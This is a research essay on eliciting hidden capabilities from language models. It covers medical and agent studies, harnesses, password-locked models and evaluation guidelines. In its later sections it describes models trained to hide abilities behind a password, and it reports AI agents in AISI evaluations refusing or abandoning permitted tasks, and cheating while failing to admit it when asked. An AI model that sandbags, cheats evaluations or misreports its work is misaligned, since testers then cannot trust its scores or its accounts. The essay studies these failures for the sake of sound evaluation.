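Doctors diagnosing written cases also got less out of GPT-4 than it produced alone, even though this task, unlike hacking, doesn't require tools that an ordinary chatbot lacks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. All of them could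 use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points above the doctors without it. By these estimates, the doctors who used GPT-4 gained about an eighth of the improvement it could have given them.

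The 16-point difference is uncertain because it rests on only 18 answers from the model, three for each case, and the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points. The marking scheme also gives credit for each finding listed for or against a diagnosis, which favours a model that writes everything out over a doctor in a hurry. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while 16 of the 25 doctors with access to GPT-4 used language models less than once a month.

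Poor prompting is a plausible explanation, and so is a tendency to dismiss correct suggestions that contradict a first impression. But *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that Goh and colleagues tested neither. Doctors who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points, while the other doctors lost half a point, but neither change is distinguishable from zero.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how doctors worked with the model. They gave 70 doctors a customised GPT-4 and used the same cases and marking scheme. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case. The model then produced its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and listed where the two assessments agreed and disagreed.

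Doctors who answered first and then consulted the model raised their average score from 75% to 82%. Those who saw the model's assessment before answering averaged 85%. The model alone averaged between 87% and 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Consulting the model afterwards closed about half of the gap between the doctors' unaided score and the model's, while seeing its assessment first closed about two thirds to four fifths.

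Lin compares the two trials and concludes that the workflow changed while the model did not. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 in the year between them, but GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, so a stronger model can't explain the improvement. The workflow may not be the only cause, though. The doctors in the second trial had more experience with generative AI (39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first), and those who answered first may have improved just by looking at the case again.

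The new workflow may have worked mainly because it gave the model the full case and the doctor a complete answer. On average, the doctors didn't improve on the model's own score, and their input could make its answers less independent. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's opinion, but when doctors pasted their answers in with the case, its list still included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. Its list matched a doctor's initial three in only 3% of cases when the model went first.

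People without medical training got much less from the models than the models could give. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group.

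In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. When they didn't, it was often because the user had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. When a model did mention a relevant condition, users failed to report one about half the time. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, and users had no good way to tell which.

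### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Low motivation and inexperience can't explain the failures of the first do-it-yourself agents, though they could explain some of the trial results. Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI, a short program that had a model write, reorder and carry out its own to-do list, appeared at almost the same time. Thousands of people tried these programs and shared changes to the code. They hoped the agents would do market research or write software unattended, but the agents often repeated themselves or lost track of the goal.

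A user gives Auto-GPT a goal, and the program asks the model for its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command. It then runs the command, returns the result to the model and repeats. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested four models in this loop on WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million Amazon products, and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. It compared them with small models trained for each task.

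| Model | WebShop, 50 tasks | ALFWorld, 134 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Auto-GPT | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude in Auto-GPT | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 in Auto-GPT | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna in Auto-GPT | 0% | 0% |
| Small model trained for the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |

GPT-4's five-task lead over Claude on WebShop could be luck, but it solved 65 tasks to Claude's 11 on ALFWorld, a gap too large to be luck.

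Yang and colleagues also passed suggestions from the small trained model to the language model. This helped GPT-4, which could already judge the suggestions, more than GPT-3.5. With five suggestions at a time on WebShop, GPT-3.5 reached 23%, about the same as the trained model alone, while GPT-4 reached 32%, higher than either it or the trained model scored alone. On ALFWorld, a single suggestion at a time lowered GPT-3.5's score to 3% but raised GPT-4's to 51.5%.

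The weaker models may have had the ability despite these failures. Vicuna scored zero because it couldn't write its replies in the required format, which a better harness might have fixed. Yang and colleagues also expected more worked examples to help Claude and GPT-3.5. But Google's Naptime harness had also helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that the weaker models may have lacked the ability after all.

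Early agents probably lacked reliability over many steps more than anything else. As in Gwern's toy model, small gains on each step add up over a long task, so a moderately better model can make a frustrating loop useful. Claude Code still runs much the same loop of command and result, with better tools, and with Opus 4.6 it solved RAND's challenges almost unattended. Users' enthusiasm could not make up for the lack of reliability in 2023, but on short tasks with a clear check, such as InterCode's, models of the GPT-4 generation could do more than users got from them.

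### Research papers that test yesterday's models

Researchers can also get less than current models could give by testing older ones or leaving useful settings off. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. They identified 18,574 such papers by having a language model read the abstracts.

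To measure how far behind the tested models were, they used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from that of the best public model at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers they could score. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

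The headline figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts Gringras and Salahshoor could read included test dates, so for the rest they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, though those papers may come from more careful researchers, who would tend to choose newer models. The gap remains under every assumption, but it may be only a third of the headline size.

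An old model's low score may be the best that model can do rather than a result of poor elicitation. Unreported settings are a more direct problem for anyone estimating what a model can do. Of 1,044 papers on models that could reason step by step, only 2.2% said in the abstract whether reasoning was on. Of the full texts available for such models, 21.2% did. Reasoning effort can change a score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's standard harness, so a reader who doesn't know the setting can't tell whether a model failed because of its own limits or because of how it was tested.

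Readers often don't see the model's name either. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, so a test of a cheap model with reasoning off can lead to a headline about what AI can't do. Even a careful paper can mislead this way. Bean and colleagues name their three models in the abstract, but their discussion refers to "current generations of LLMs", although GPT-4o, one of the three, was 21 months old when the study appeared.

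Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better settings. They found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. Negative conclusions are still more likely to go out of date, because a newer model can usually do what an older one could and may also succeed where it failed. Gringras and Salahshoor also propose a reporting checklist.

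### What the unsuccessful users lacked

The medical users had no test that could show which of the model's answers were right. Greenblatt could throw away thousands of wrong programs because his computer tested them, but a patient who gets two suggestions from a chatbot must choose between them with the same limited knowledge that made them ask. Doctors know more, but these doctors had only an hour for up to six cases and couldn't order medical tests to check the answers.

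RAND's participants had a verifier, since a flag is either right or wrong. But a verifier helps only people who can make many attempts, and the participants had eight hours and had to carry out each attempt by hand. Claude Code needed no more security knowledge from its user than the novices had, but it could try a command, read the error and try again within seconds. Auto-GPT's users had that kind of automation, months of time and a community that shared its code, but their main problem was the model.

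Trials also prevent participants from copying each other's methods, which is what makes a crowd effective. If one of the 78 or so people in RAND's AI group had found a method that made a model succeed, the group's success rate would have risen by little more than a percentage point. Outside the trial, the others could have used the method the next day.

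## How quickly and how far: the cases compared

RAND's participants worked with AI for up to eight hours and gained too little for the trial to detect. Taelin's entrants took two days to raise the success rate on his puzzle from about 10% to 90%. The table compares these results with the other main cases, using an arrow to separate the default score from the elicited score. In the last three rows, users got little from the model.

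| Model and task | Time to result | Default → elicited | Means | Cost | Check on answers | Held on held-out tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, arithmetic problems | 2 months after announcement | 3.3% → 19.0% | One added sentence | None | Calculator | Yes |
| LLaMA 7B, texts of 8,192 tokens | 4 months after release | Perplexity over 1,000 → 16.1 | Positions divided by 4 | None | Perplexity | Yes |
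| Claude 3 Opus, A::B puzzle | 2 days into the contest | About 10% → 90% | Long prompt | $10,000 prize | Short program | Yes |
| GPT-4o, InterCode hacking tasks | 5 weeks of work | 31% → 93% | New harness, up to 5 attempts | Not reported | Flag | Not tested |
| Various agents, Palisade's first contest | 48 hours | No default → 19 of 20 | Harnesses | 17 to 500 hours of work | Flag | Yes |
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | 1 month after release | 5% → 43% | About 8,000 programs per puzzle | $40,000 | Example pairs | Yes |
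| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games | 4 months after the benchmark | 13.3% → 99% | Coding agent | $400 by subscription | Game's response | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games | No search needed | 54.8% → 99.9% | Preserved reasoning, compaction | $18,817 | Game's response | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Erdős problem 1196 | 2 months at most | Unsolved → proved | One plain prompt | A subscription | Experts, then Lean | Does not apply |
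| 2025 chatbots, RAND's attack chains | Up to 8 hours | No significant gain | Chat | – | Flag | – |
| GPT-4, doctors' diagnoses | 1 hour | Doctors 74% → 76%; model alone 92% | Chat | – | None | – |
| GPT-4 in Auto-GPT, WebShop | Weeks of public use | No default → 24% | Simple agent loop | – | Shop's score | – |

The GPT-3 figures date from 2022, when Kojima tested the original 175-billion-parameter model on MultiArith, a set of school problems that each need several calculations. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the model's score from 3.3% to 19.0%. When the prompt included eight solved examples, writing out the intermediate steps in those examples raised the score from 8.1% to 44.3%. The players never measured the effect they discovered, so these are the closest figures available for its elicitation gap, although the players had tried different problems.

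Subtracting the default score from the elicited one is safe for GPT-6 Astra, because ARC Prize kept the weights, the games and the reasoning effort the same. It is less safe for A::B, where the lower score covers various models, and for ARC-AGI-1, where the two sets of puzzles may differ. On InterCode and the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the higher score came with more attempts or a looser limit on actions. RAND's two studies used different models, so their results can't be subtracted. LLaMA's perplexity is on a different scale from the other scores.

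A model can have more than one default score on the same questions. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured the benefit of written reasoning against two kinds of direct answer. For requested answers, they asked the model for the answer alone. For forced answers, they also wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. With written reasoning, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, scored 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones on the same 398 competition problems. Its reasoning mode was off, but it still wrote at length on 79% of the problems when asked not to, so its requested score already included most of the gain. Among 29 open-weight models, switching between the two kinds of direct answer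 changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs.

Kojima's plain prompt also starts the answer for the model, with words such as "The answer is". It therefore resembles the forced version, which tends to give the larger gain.

The times also need careful comparison because they don't all start from the same event. For GPT-3 and LLaMA, the time is counted from when the model appeared, and for A::B, from when Taelin announced the prize. GPT-5.6 Sol's four months mostly reflect how long Rodionov took to develop his agent, which he had already described in May with an older model. Once a method is public, users can run the next model in it within days of the model's release.

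### Why a crowd finds what a few testers miss

In repeated sampling, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *p* is 0.1%, ten testers making one attempt each have a 1% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 users have a 99.995% chance. About 3,000 attempts are enough for a 95% chance.

Real attempts aren't independent, because people read the same advice and try the same things. Suppose the 10,000 users fall into 100 groups, and everyone in a group tries essentially the same prompt. The crowd makes only 100 different attempts, and its chance of success drops to 9.5%. A company's testers overlap too, so ten colleagues with the same training may be no more effective than two or three independent testers.

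Copying also helps, because a shared partial success gives everyone a better starting point. If one user's post raises *p* from 0.1% to 2%, at least one of the same 100 different attempts will succeed 87% of the time. The A::B entrants and Berman built on other people's work in this way.

The formula also assumes that *p* is known. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model lacks a capability, and a 10% chance that it has it and each attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 users succeeds is about 10%, not 99.995%. They will almost certainly find the capability if the model has it, but no number of attempts helps if it doesn't.

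On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, repeated attempts solved far fewer tasks than the simple formula predicts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports that three models averaged 67.6% with one attempt per task and 82.0% with five, when test cases identified any success among them. If every attempt at every task had a 67.6% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 99.6% of the tasks, and about one and a half would have been enough to reach 82.0%. The likely reason for the gap is that the models nearly always solve some of the tasks and almost never solve others, so extra attempts help only with those in between.

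Someone also has to recognise the success. In 10,000 attempts with *p* = 0.1%, a check that wrongly accepts 1% of failures will pass about 10 real successes and 100 false ones, so only about one in eleven accepted answers is right. A flag or a proof checker avoids this problem.

### How choosing the best result inflates it

Suppose 20 harnesses each have a true success rate of 50% on a certain kind of task. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, chance moves each score by about 5 points in either direction, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 59%. On 25 tasks, the best will typically score about 69%. If the winner is rerun on new tasks, it will score about 50%. Reported scores are biased upward in the same way when a public leaderboard shows only the top entries, or when an engineer tries many prompts and reports the best one.

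The Terminal-Bench study tested this with a program that repeatedly rewrote a harness in response to its failures. The researchers ran the search on 45 tasks, chose the best harness on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after rewriting. When they searched and reported on the same tasks, counting a task as solved if any of five rounds solved it, the score was 79.0%. Five attempts with the original harness had scored 82.0%, so the rewriting added nothing.

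*DarwinX* (2026) reports a better result on the same benchmark and argues that extra computation can't explain it. GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% in an evolved harness and 78.0% in a neutral one, even though the neutral harness had the higher reasoning effort. On the six tasks that only the evolved harness solved, it used four times as many tokens, mostly to check its work and try again. On the 69 tasks that both solved, it took almost the same number of turns. This shows that the evolved harness adds work where it is needed. But the five-point lead is fewer than five tasks out of 89, and a fair comparison would also let the neutral harness retry its failures.

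Choosing the tasks can have the same effect as choosing the harness. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games and found an average of 9.2% in a close copy of the standard harness and 71.8% in the Provider Adapter. The gap is real for those games, but games were included only if their published gap was at least 20 points, so it overstates the gap to expect on other games. Scores also vary by chance, as two runs of one game with identical settings scored 58.2% and 18.1%.

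### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are a poor measure of size, since raising a score from 5% to 15% can be much harder than raising it from 50% to 60%. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring every improvement by the training it replaces. Take a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, and let *C*′ be the compute that a model of the same family would need to reach the improved score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is then

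*C*′ / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helps as much, on that benchmark, as training with five times the compute.

On GSM8K, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model gained more from chain-of-thought prompting than it would have from growing to 540 billion parameters. Google trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore improved the smaller model's score by more than a roughly ninefold increase in training compute (540/62) would have. It required no extra training, though it made each answer up to ten times as long.

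Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. Some required fine-tuning, which usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Gains varied widely between tasks. A model taught to use several tools had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but none on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. OpenAI used human raters' preferences to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. This produced a gain above 3,900 as measured by raters' preferences, but none on many standard language benchmarks.

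Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and the method sometimes fails. Davidson and colleagues took all their data from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose benchmarks that suited their techniques. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which exaggerates the gain of 9. Newer models showed smaller gains from chain of thought. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to another set of results, they got a gain of 1.2 million on MATH, which they considered implausible.

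A gain also can't always be converted into an equivalent amount of training. Kojima tested GPT-3 in four sizes, from 0.3 to 175 billion parameters, and with the plain prompt they scored 2.0%, 1.3%, 1.5% and 3.3%. These scores are too flat to estimate how much more training would have produced the 19.0% reached by adding one sentence to the prompt. Gwern uses the term "hidden scaling" for this pattern, in which larger models improve at written-out reasoning while their direct answers stay equally bad. A similar problem arises with agents, because a model without any harness can't play a game or break into a computer at all.

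For these reasons, most rows of the table list no compute-equivalent gain. A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), puts the gain of reasoning models over similar models without reasoning training at roughly 10 on mathematics and science questions, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training changed the weights, so not all of the gain is elicitation. But with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, about half of the gain came from letting the same weights reason for longer. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined.

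### Elicited or created

A large gain doesn't show whether the model already had the capability. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a model with a latent capability and a model that lacks it can score the same with no examples. The latent capability, however, may need very little data and computing to bring out.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as everything it can produce in practice with a limited number of attempts. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours already in that set more frequent, and creation if it adds new ones.

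Training that brings out an existing ability can look as if it created a new one. Reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original behaviour in effect multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*R*/*β*) and then rescales the total to 1. *R* is the answer's reward, and a smaller *β* lets the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose the right answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, and all other answers have a reward of 0. At *β* = 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 7%. At *β* = 0.1, it rises to 99.6%. The model then goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, but anyone who had sampled a few hundred answers before training would almost certainly have seen the right one.

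Harnesses are harder to classify. Consider a task of ten steps, where the model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. With a harness that checks each step and has the model retry until the step is right, the task takes about 100 tries in total. The weights are the same and the model took every step, but the model and harness together can do something the model couldn't do alone in any realistic number of attempts.

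Two papers give reasons to credit the harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model able to carry out every step of a harness may be unable to represent the whole computation. It studies models trained from scratch on nested brackets and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built harnesses for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The best harnesses captured regularities of the benchmark in ordinary code, some of which worked out the answer once the model had extracted the facts. Harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself helped much less.

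Users can perform everything in such a harness, so the distinction makes no difference to what they will achieve. It does matter for predicting how far a gain will carry over, since code written for one benchmark is useless on the next. Held-out results, in the first table, are one test of this. Three others help: whether the weights stayed the same, whether the gain recurs with other people or models, and how much knowledge of the task the user supplied. (Palisade's contest is missing here because its agents had no default score.)

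| Case | Weights unchanged? | Repeated elsewhere? | Task knowledge supplied | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, written steps | Yes | Yes, in many large models | None | Elicited |
| LLaMA, longer texts | Yes, before fine-tuning | Yes, in Llama 2 and others | None about the texts | Elicited, but limited without fine-tuning |
| Claude 3 Opus, A::B | Yes | In GPT-4; one user's attempts failed with Claude 3 Sonnet | Thousands of tokens on one puzzle | Execution elicited, format supplied |
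| GPT-4o, InterCode | Yes | Similar gains on other hacking tasks | General tools, tuned on the same tasks | Mostly elicited, size uncertain |
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | Yes, with a related method | How to treat puzzles as programs | Rules elicited, search supplied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 99% on public games | Yes | Yes, by several groups and models | Advice on this type of game | Partly elicited |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | Yes | In Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games | None | Elicited |
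| GPT-5.4 Pro, problem 1196 | Yes | Once, by a newer model after publication | None | Elicited |

The GPT-6 Astra and GPT-3 cases pass all the tests, because general methods with no knowledge of the task improved results on problems that nobody had tuned them for. Problem 1196 is nearly as strong a case, even though it is a single success, because a random guess can't produce a correct proof. The A::B result held on new random rows, but it is weak evidence about other puzzles.

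GPT-5.6 Sol's 99% is the hardest case to judge. OpenAI's two settings account for 25 of the 86 points gained, and nobody has separated the causes of the other 61. GPT-6 Astra's home-made simulators make it more plausible that GPT-5.6 Sol needed the tools more than the advice, but Astra is a different model.

The medical trials don't need these tests, because the models had already shown the capability when they worked alone.

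### What goes with quick gains, and with none

The largest and easiest gains came where the default test had left out something the model needed, such as room to write, its own earlier reasoning or the output of its tools. Lencevicius tested this in a controlled experiment with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. Each episode gave the model a fact that it needed much later to choose among ten options. With its full history, the model always chose correctly. When the harness dropped the older turns, it was right only 7.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When it could look the fact up again, it did so and was right every time.

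This may explain why harnesses matter so much on ARC-AGI-3 and so little in Liu and Han's comparison of coding harnesses. An agent can reopen a file if it forgets what was in it, but if it forgets what it worked out about a game, it has to repeat the work, often using more moves. In Lencevicius's tests of Gemini, replacing old turns with a summary instead of deleting them closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses, without preserving the model's private reasoning. The model was also invited to take notes in that version, and without the invitation, the summary closed 43% of the gap. Each setting had only one counted run per game, so these percentages could change a good deal.

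People found capabilities faster when each attempt took little effort and could be checked automatically, as with A::B, the hacking contests and Greenblatt's programs. A prize or a public dare also helped by drawing people to the same problem at the same time. There was no prize for GPT-3, and its players took two months to find a capability that one sentence could bring out.

The model also has to be capable enough. "Let's think step by step" raised the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's score on MultiArith only from 1.5% to 2.3%, and it lowered the score of OPT, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, from 3.7% to 2.2%. Written reasoning also doesn't help when a question has no steps to work through. It lowered a later GPT-3 model's score from 68.8% to 64.6% on everyday questions, such as where a well-used toy car is likely to be, sometimes because the model produced several answers and failed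 to choose one.

More compute doesn't always make up for missing training. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models without reasoning training plateau below reasoning models, even with ten times the compute. Karan and Du's sampler came close to matching further training, which suggests that the plateau depends on how the compute is used. But that result came from a model its developer had already specialised in mathematics.

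Gains also shrink once the default is good. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, lists software-task scores ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers fewer harnesses and mixes two models, so the selection may explain part of the narrowing. A stronger model also leaves less room for improvement on an old benchmark. The gap can widen again on a new, harder benchmark, as it did when ARC Prize replaced static puzzles with games.

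## Testing a model so that users find less later

Many of the largest gains came from restoring something ordinary that the first test had left out, so a careful developer could have found them before release. But a tester who has fixed every visible fault still doesn't know how much ability is left to find, because nobody knows the best score the model could reach. Researchers can work around this by hiding an ability in a model and measuring how much of it they can recover.

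### An ability locked behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on good answers to prompts with the password and a weaker model's answers to prompts without it. The weaker model had only 1 billion parameters in three of the four main tasks. A tester who doesn't know the password tries to bring the locked model's score as close as possible to the ceiling, which is its score with the password.

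Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that need a long answer, such as programming and competition mathematics. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a whole solution. Training on one subject or difficulty level usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

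When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on poor answers from Llama 7B, the models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their full ability, however many answers they trained on. This weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic looked for dangerous capabilities in Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

A tester who can grade answers but has no good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers every time. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining bugs. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced correct solutions. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model had learned to imitate random text,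 because there were no good answers to reinforce.

The experiments are little help in judging prompts, because the researchers made no special effort to build locks that would resist clever ones.

A capability hidden by a trained-in lock may also be easier to recover than one that is hidden naturally. The model can learn a simple rule, to imitate the weak model unless the password is there, and a few examples may be enough to switch that rule off. For most tasks, the researchers had also trained the strong behaviour directly, which probably made it easier to recover. To test whether locks added late are unusually easy to remove, they trained small models from scratch with the lock already in place. Those models took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small.

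A bigger difference is that many natural gaps between what a model shows and what it can do come from outside its weights, for example from the harness, the software that runs the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded its reasoning, and GPT-4o did badly on InterCode when it was given only its last five actions. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their password-locked models don't show what tools could add, so a tester who can unlock every one of them has checked the fine-tuning method but not the harness.

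### How little training is enough

Models without a lock also respond to very small changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, compares models before and after full fine-tuning. In the best case, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered half of the difference in score. Training between 1,000 and tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 10,000 parameters are one in 700,000, so the result fits Morris and colleagues' finding with 13 numbers. But full fine-tuning may teach a model new things, in which case some of the difference was not latent.

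The amount a model has to learn can help to separate elicitation from teaching. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* measures it in bits, as

Σ −log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) − Σ −log₂ *q*(*y*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the right answer just before training on example *i*, and *q*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the finished model gives it. Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, which costs 2 bits per question. If one example is enough to make it answer everything else correctly and with certainty, the total is 2 bits. If it keeps guessing for 50 examples and only then gets everything right, the total is 100 bits. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that uses the same measure, found that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the capability was already there.

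A tester who can fine-tune the model can quickly check for a latent ability by training it on a handful of good examples of a task and seeing whether its score jumps. The check needs at least one example of the task, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought of, such as GPT-3's ability to build websites.

### Settings first, then the failed runs

The full abilities of real models are unknown, so testers need rules for how much effort to put into drawing them out. METR (2024) published example guidelines that aim for a score reflecting what moderate further effort would reach, without making the tester do all of that work. METR described its advice as reasoned guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that way, but AISI has since published evidence on several of the same points.

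The easiest step is to use the settings the developer recommends, which nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The tester then has to check that the settings took effect. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking challenges. AISI had set reasoning to "high" wherever that setting was available, but the reasoning models from one of the two developers produced hardly any reasoning. AISI's harness also passed earlier messages back to the model without the reasoning behind them, the same omission that OpenAI later found in ARC Prize's harness.

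The next step is to read the failed runs. In AISI's study, a model labelled B4 refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Three other models stopped working on hard tasks and instead asked the user for help or summarised their progress. One of them wrote a long resignation message that began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration".

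How much these refusals lowered the score depends on how they were spread across tasks. Each model had ten attempts at each task, and AISI counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. If B4 had refused 30% of attempts at random, the chance of it refusing all ten attempts at a given task would have been about six in a million, and the refusals would have barely lowered the score. But on seven of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 ran hardly any commands, so its failures there aren't evidence that it couldn't solve them. AISI didn't fix the faults and rerun the tests, so their effect on the score is unknown.

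METR sorts failures into three kinds, each with its own treatment:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on nearly any task. Refusals, crashes and a prompt that cuts off the instructions all count. The tester should fix these wherever they appear, including in the final test.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The tester should try to reduce them beforehand but leave any that appear in the final test.
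- Tradeoffs have a fix that may do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes. The tester can treat them in either way, provided that leaving them in the final test follows a reasonable attempt to fix them beforehand.

When a failure is spurious, METR lets the tester rerun the task or count it as solved. The two methods can give different scores. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and refuses 15. Counting the refusals as successes gives 75%. If the model would solve the refused tasks as often as the others, rerunning them gives about 71%. The higher figure is safer for judging danger, but it assumes without testing that the model would solve every task it refused.

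Testers also need to read the transcripts of successful runs, because the model may have cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US government's testing centre uses AI tools to find cheating in its own evaluations.

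Testers need some automation because evaluations produce so much text. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool from AISI and Meridian Labs, describes one evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. A tester who asks a language model to interpret such a record must make many choices, and different choices might lead to a different conclusion. The tool therefore saves the task description and the list of target behaviours in a file that others can reuse.

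### Several harnesses and two sets of tasks

METR recommends trying several harnesses and using the one that performs best. The tester makes all improvements on a development set of tasks and takes the final score from a separate test set, so that a harness that did well by chance doesn't inflate the result. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a similar checklist for AISI staff, which calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against leaks between the development and test sets. AISI's researchers also report methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance, which would make it harder to choose the analysis after seeing the scores.

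METR lists several warning signs. A development score far above the test score suggests that the harness fits only the tasks used to build it. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on extremely hard ones may mean that the model can pass by guessing. Another sign is a total score that falls after researchers exclude or rerun faulty runs. Removing faults should raise a score, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low score on dangerous skills.

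### Score against effort, and when to stop

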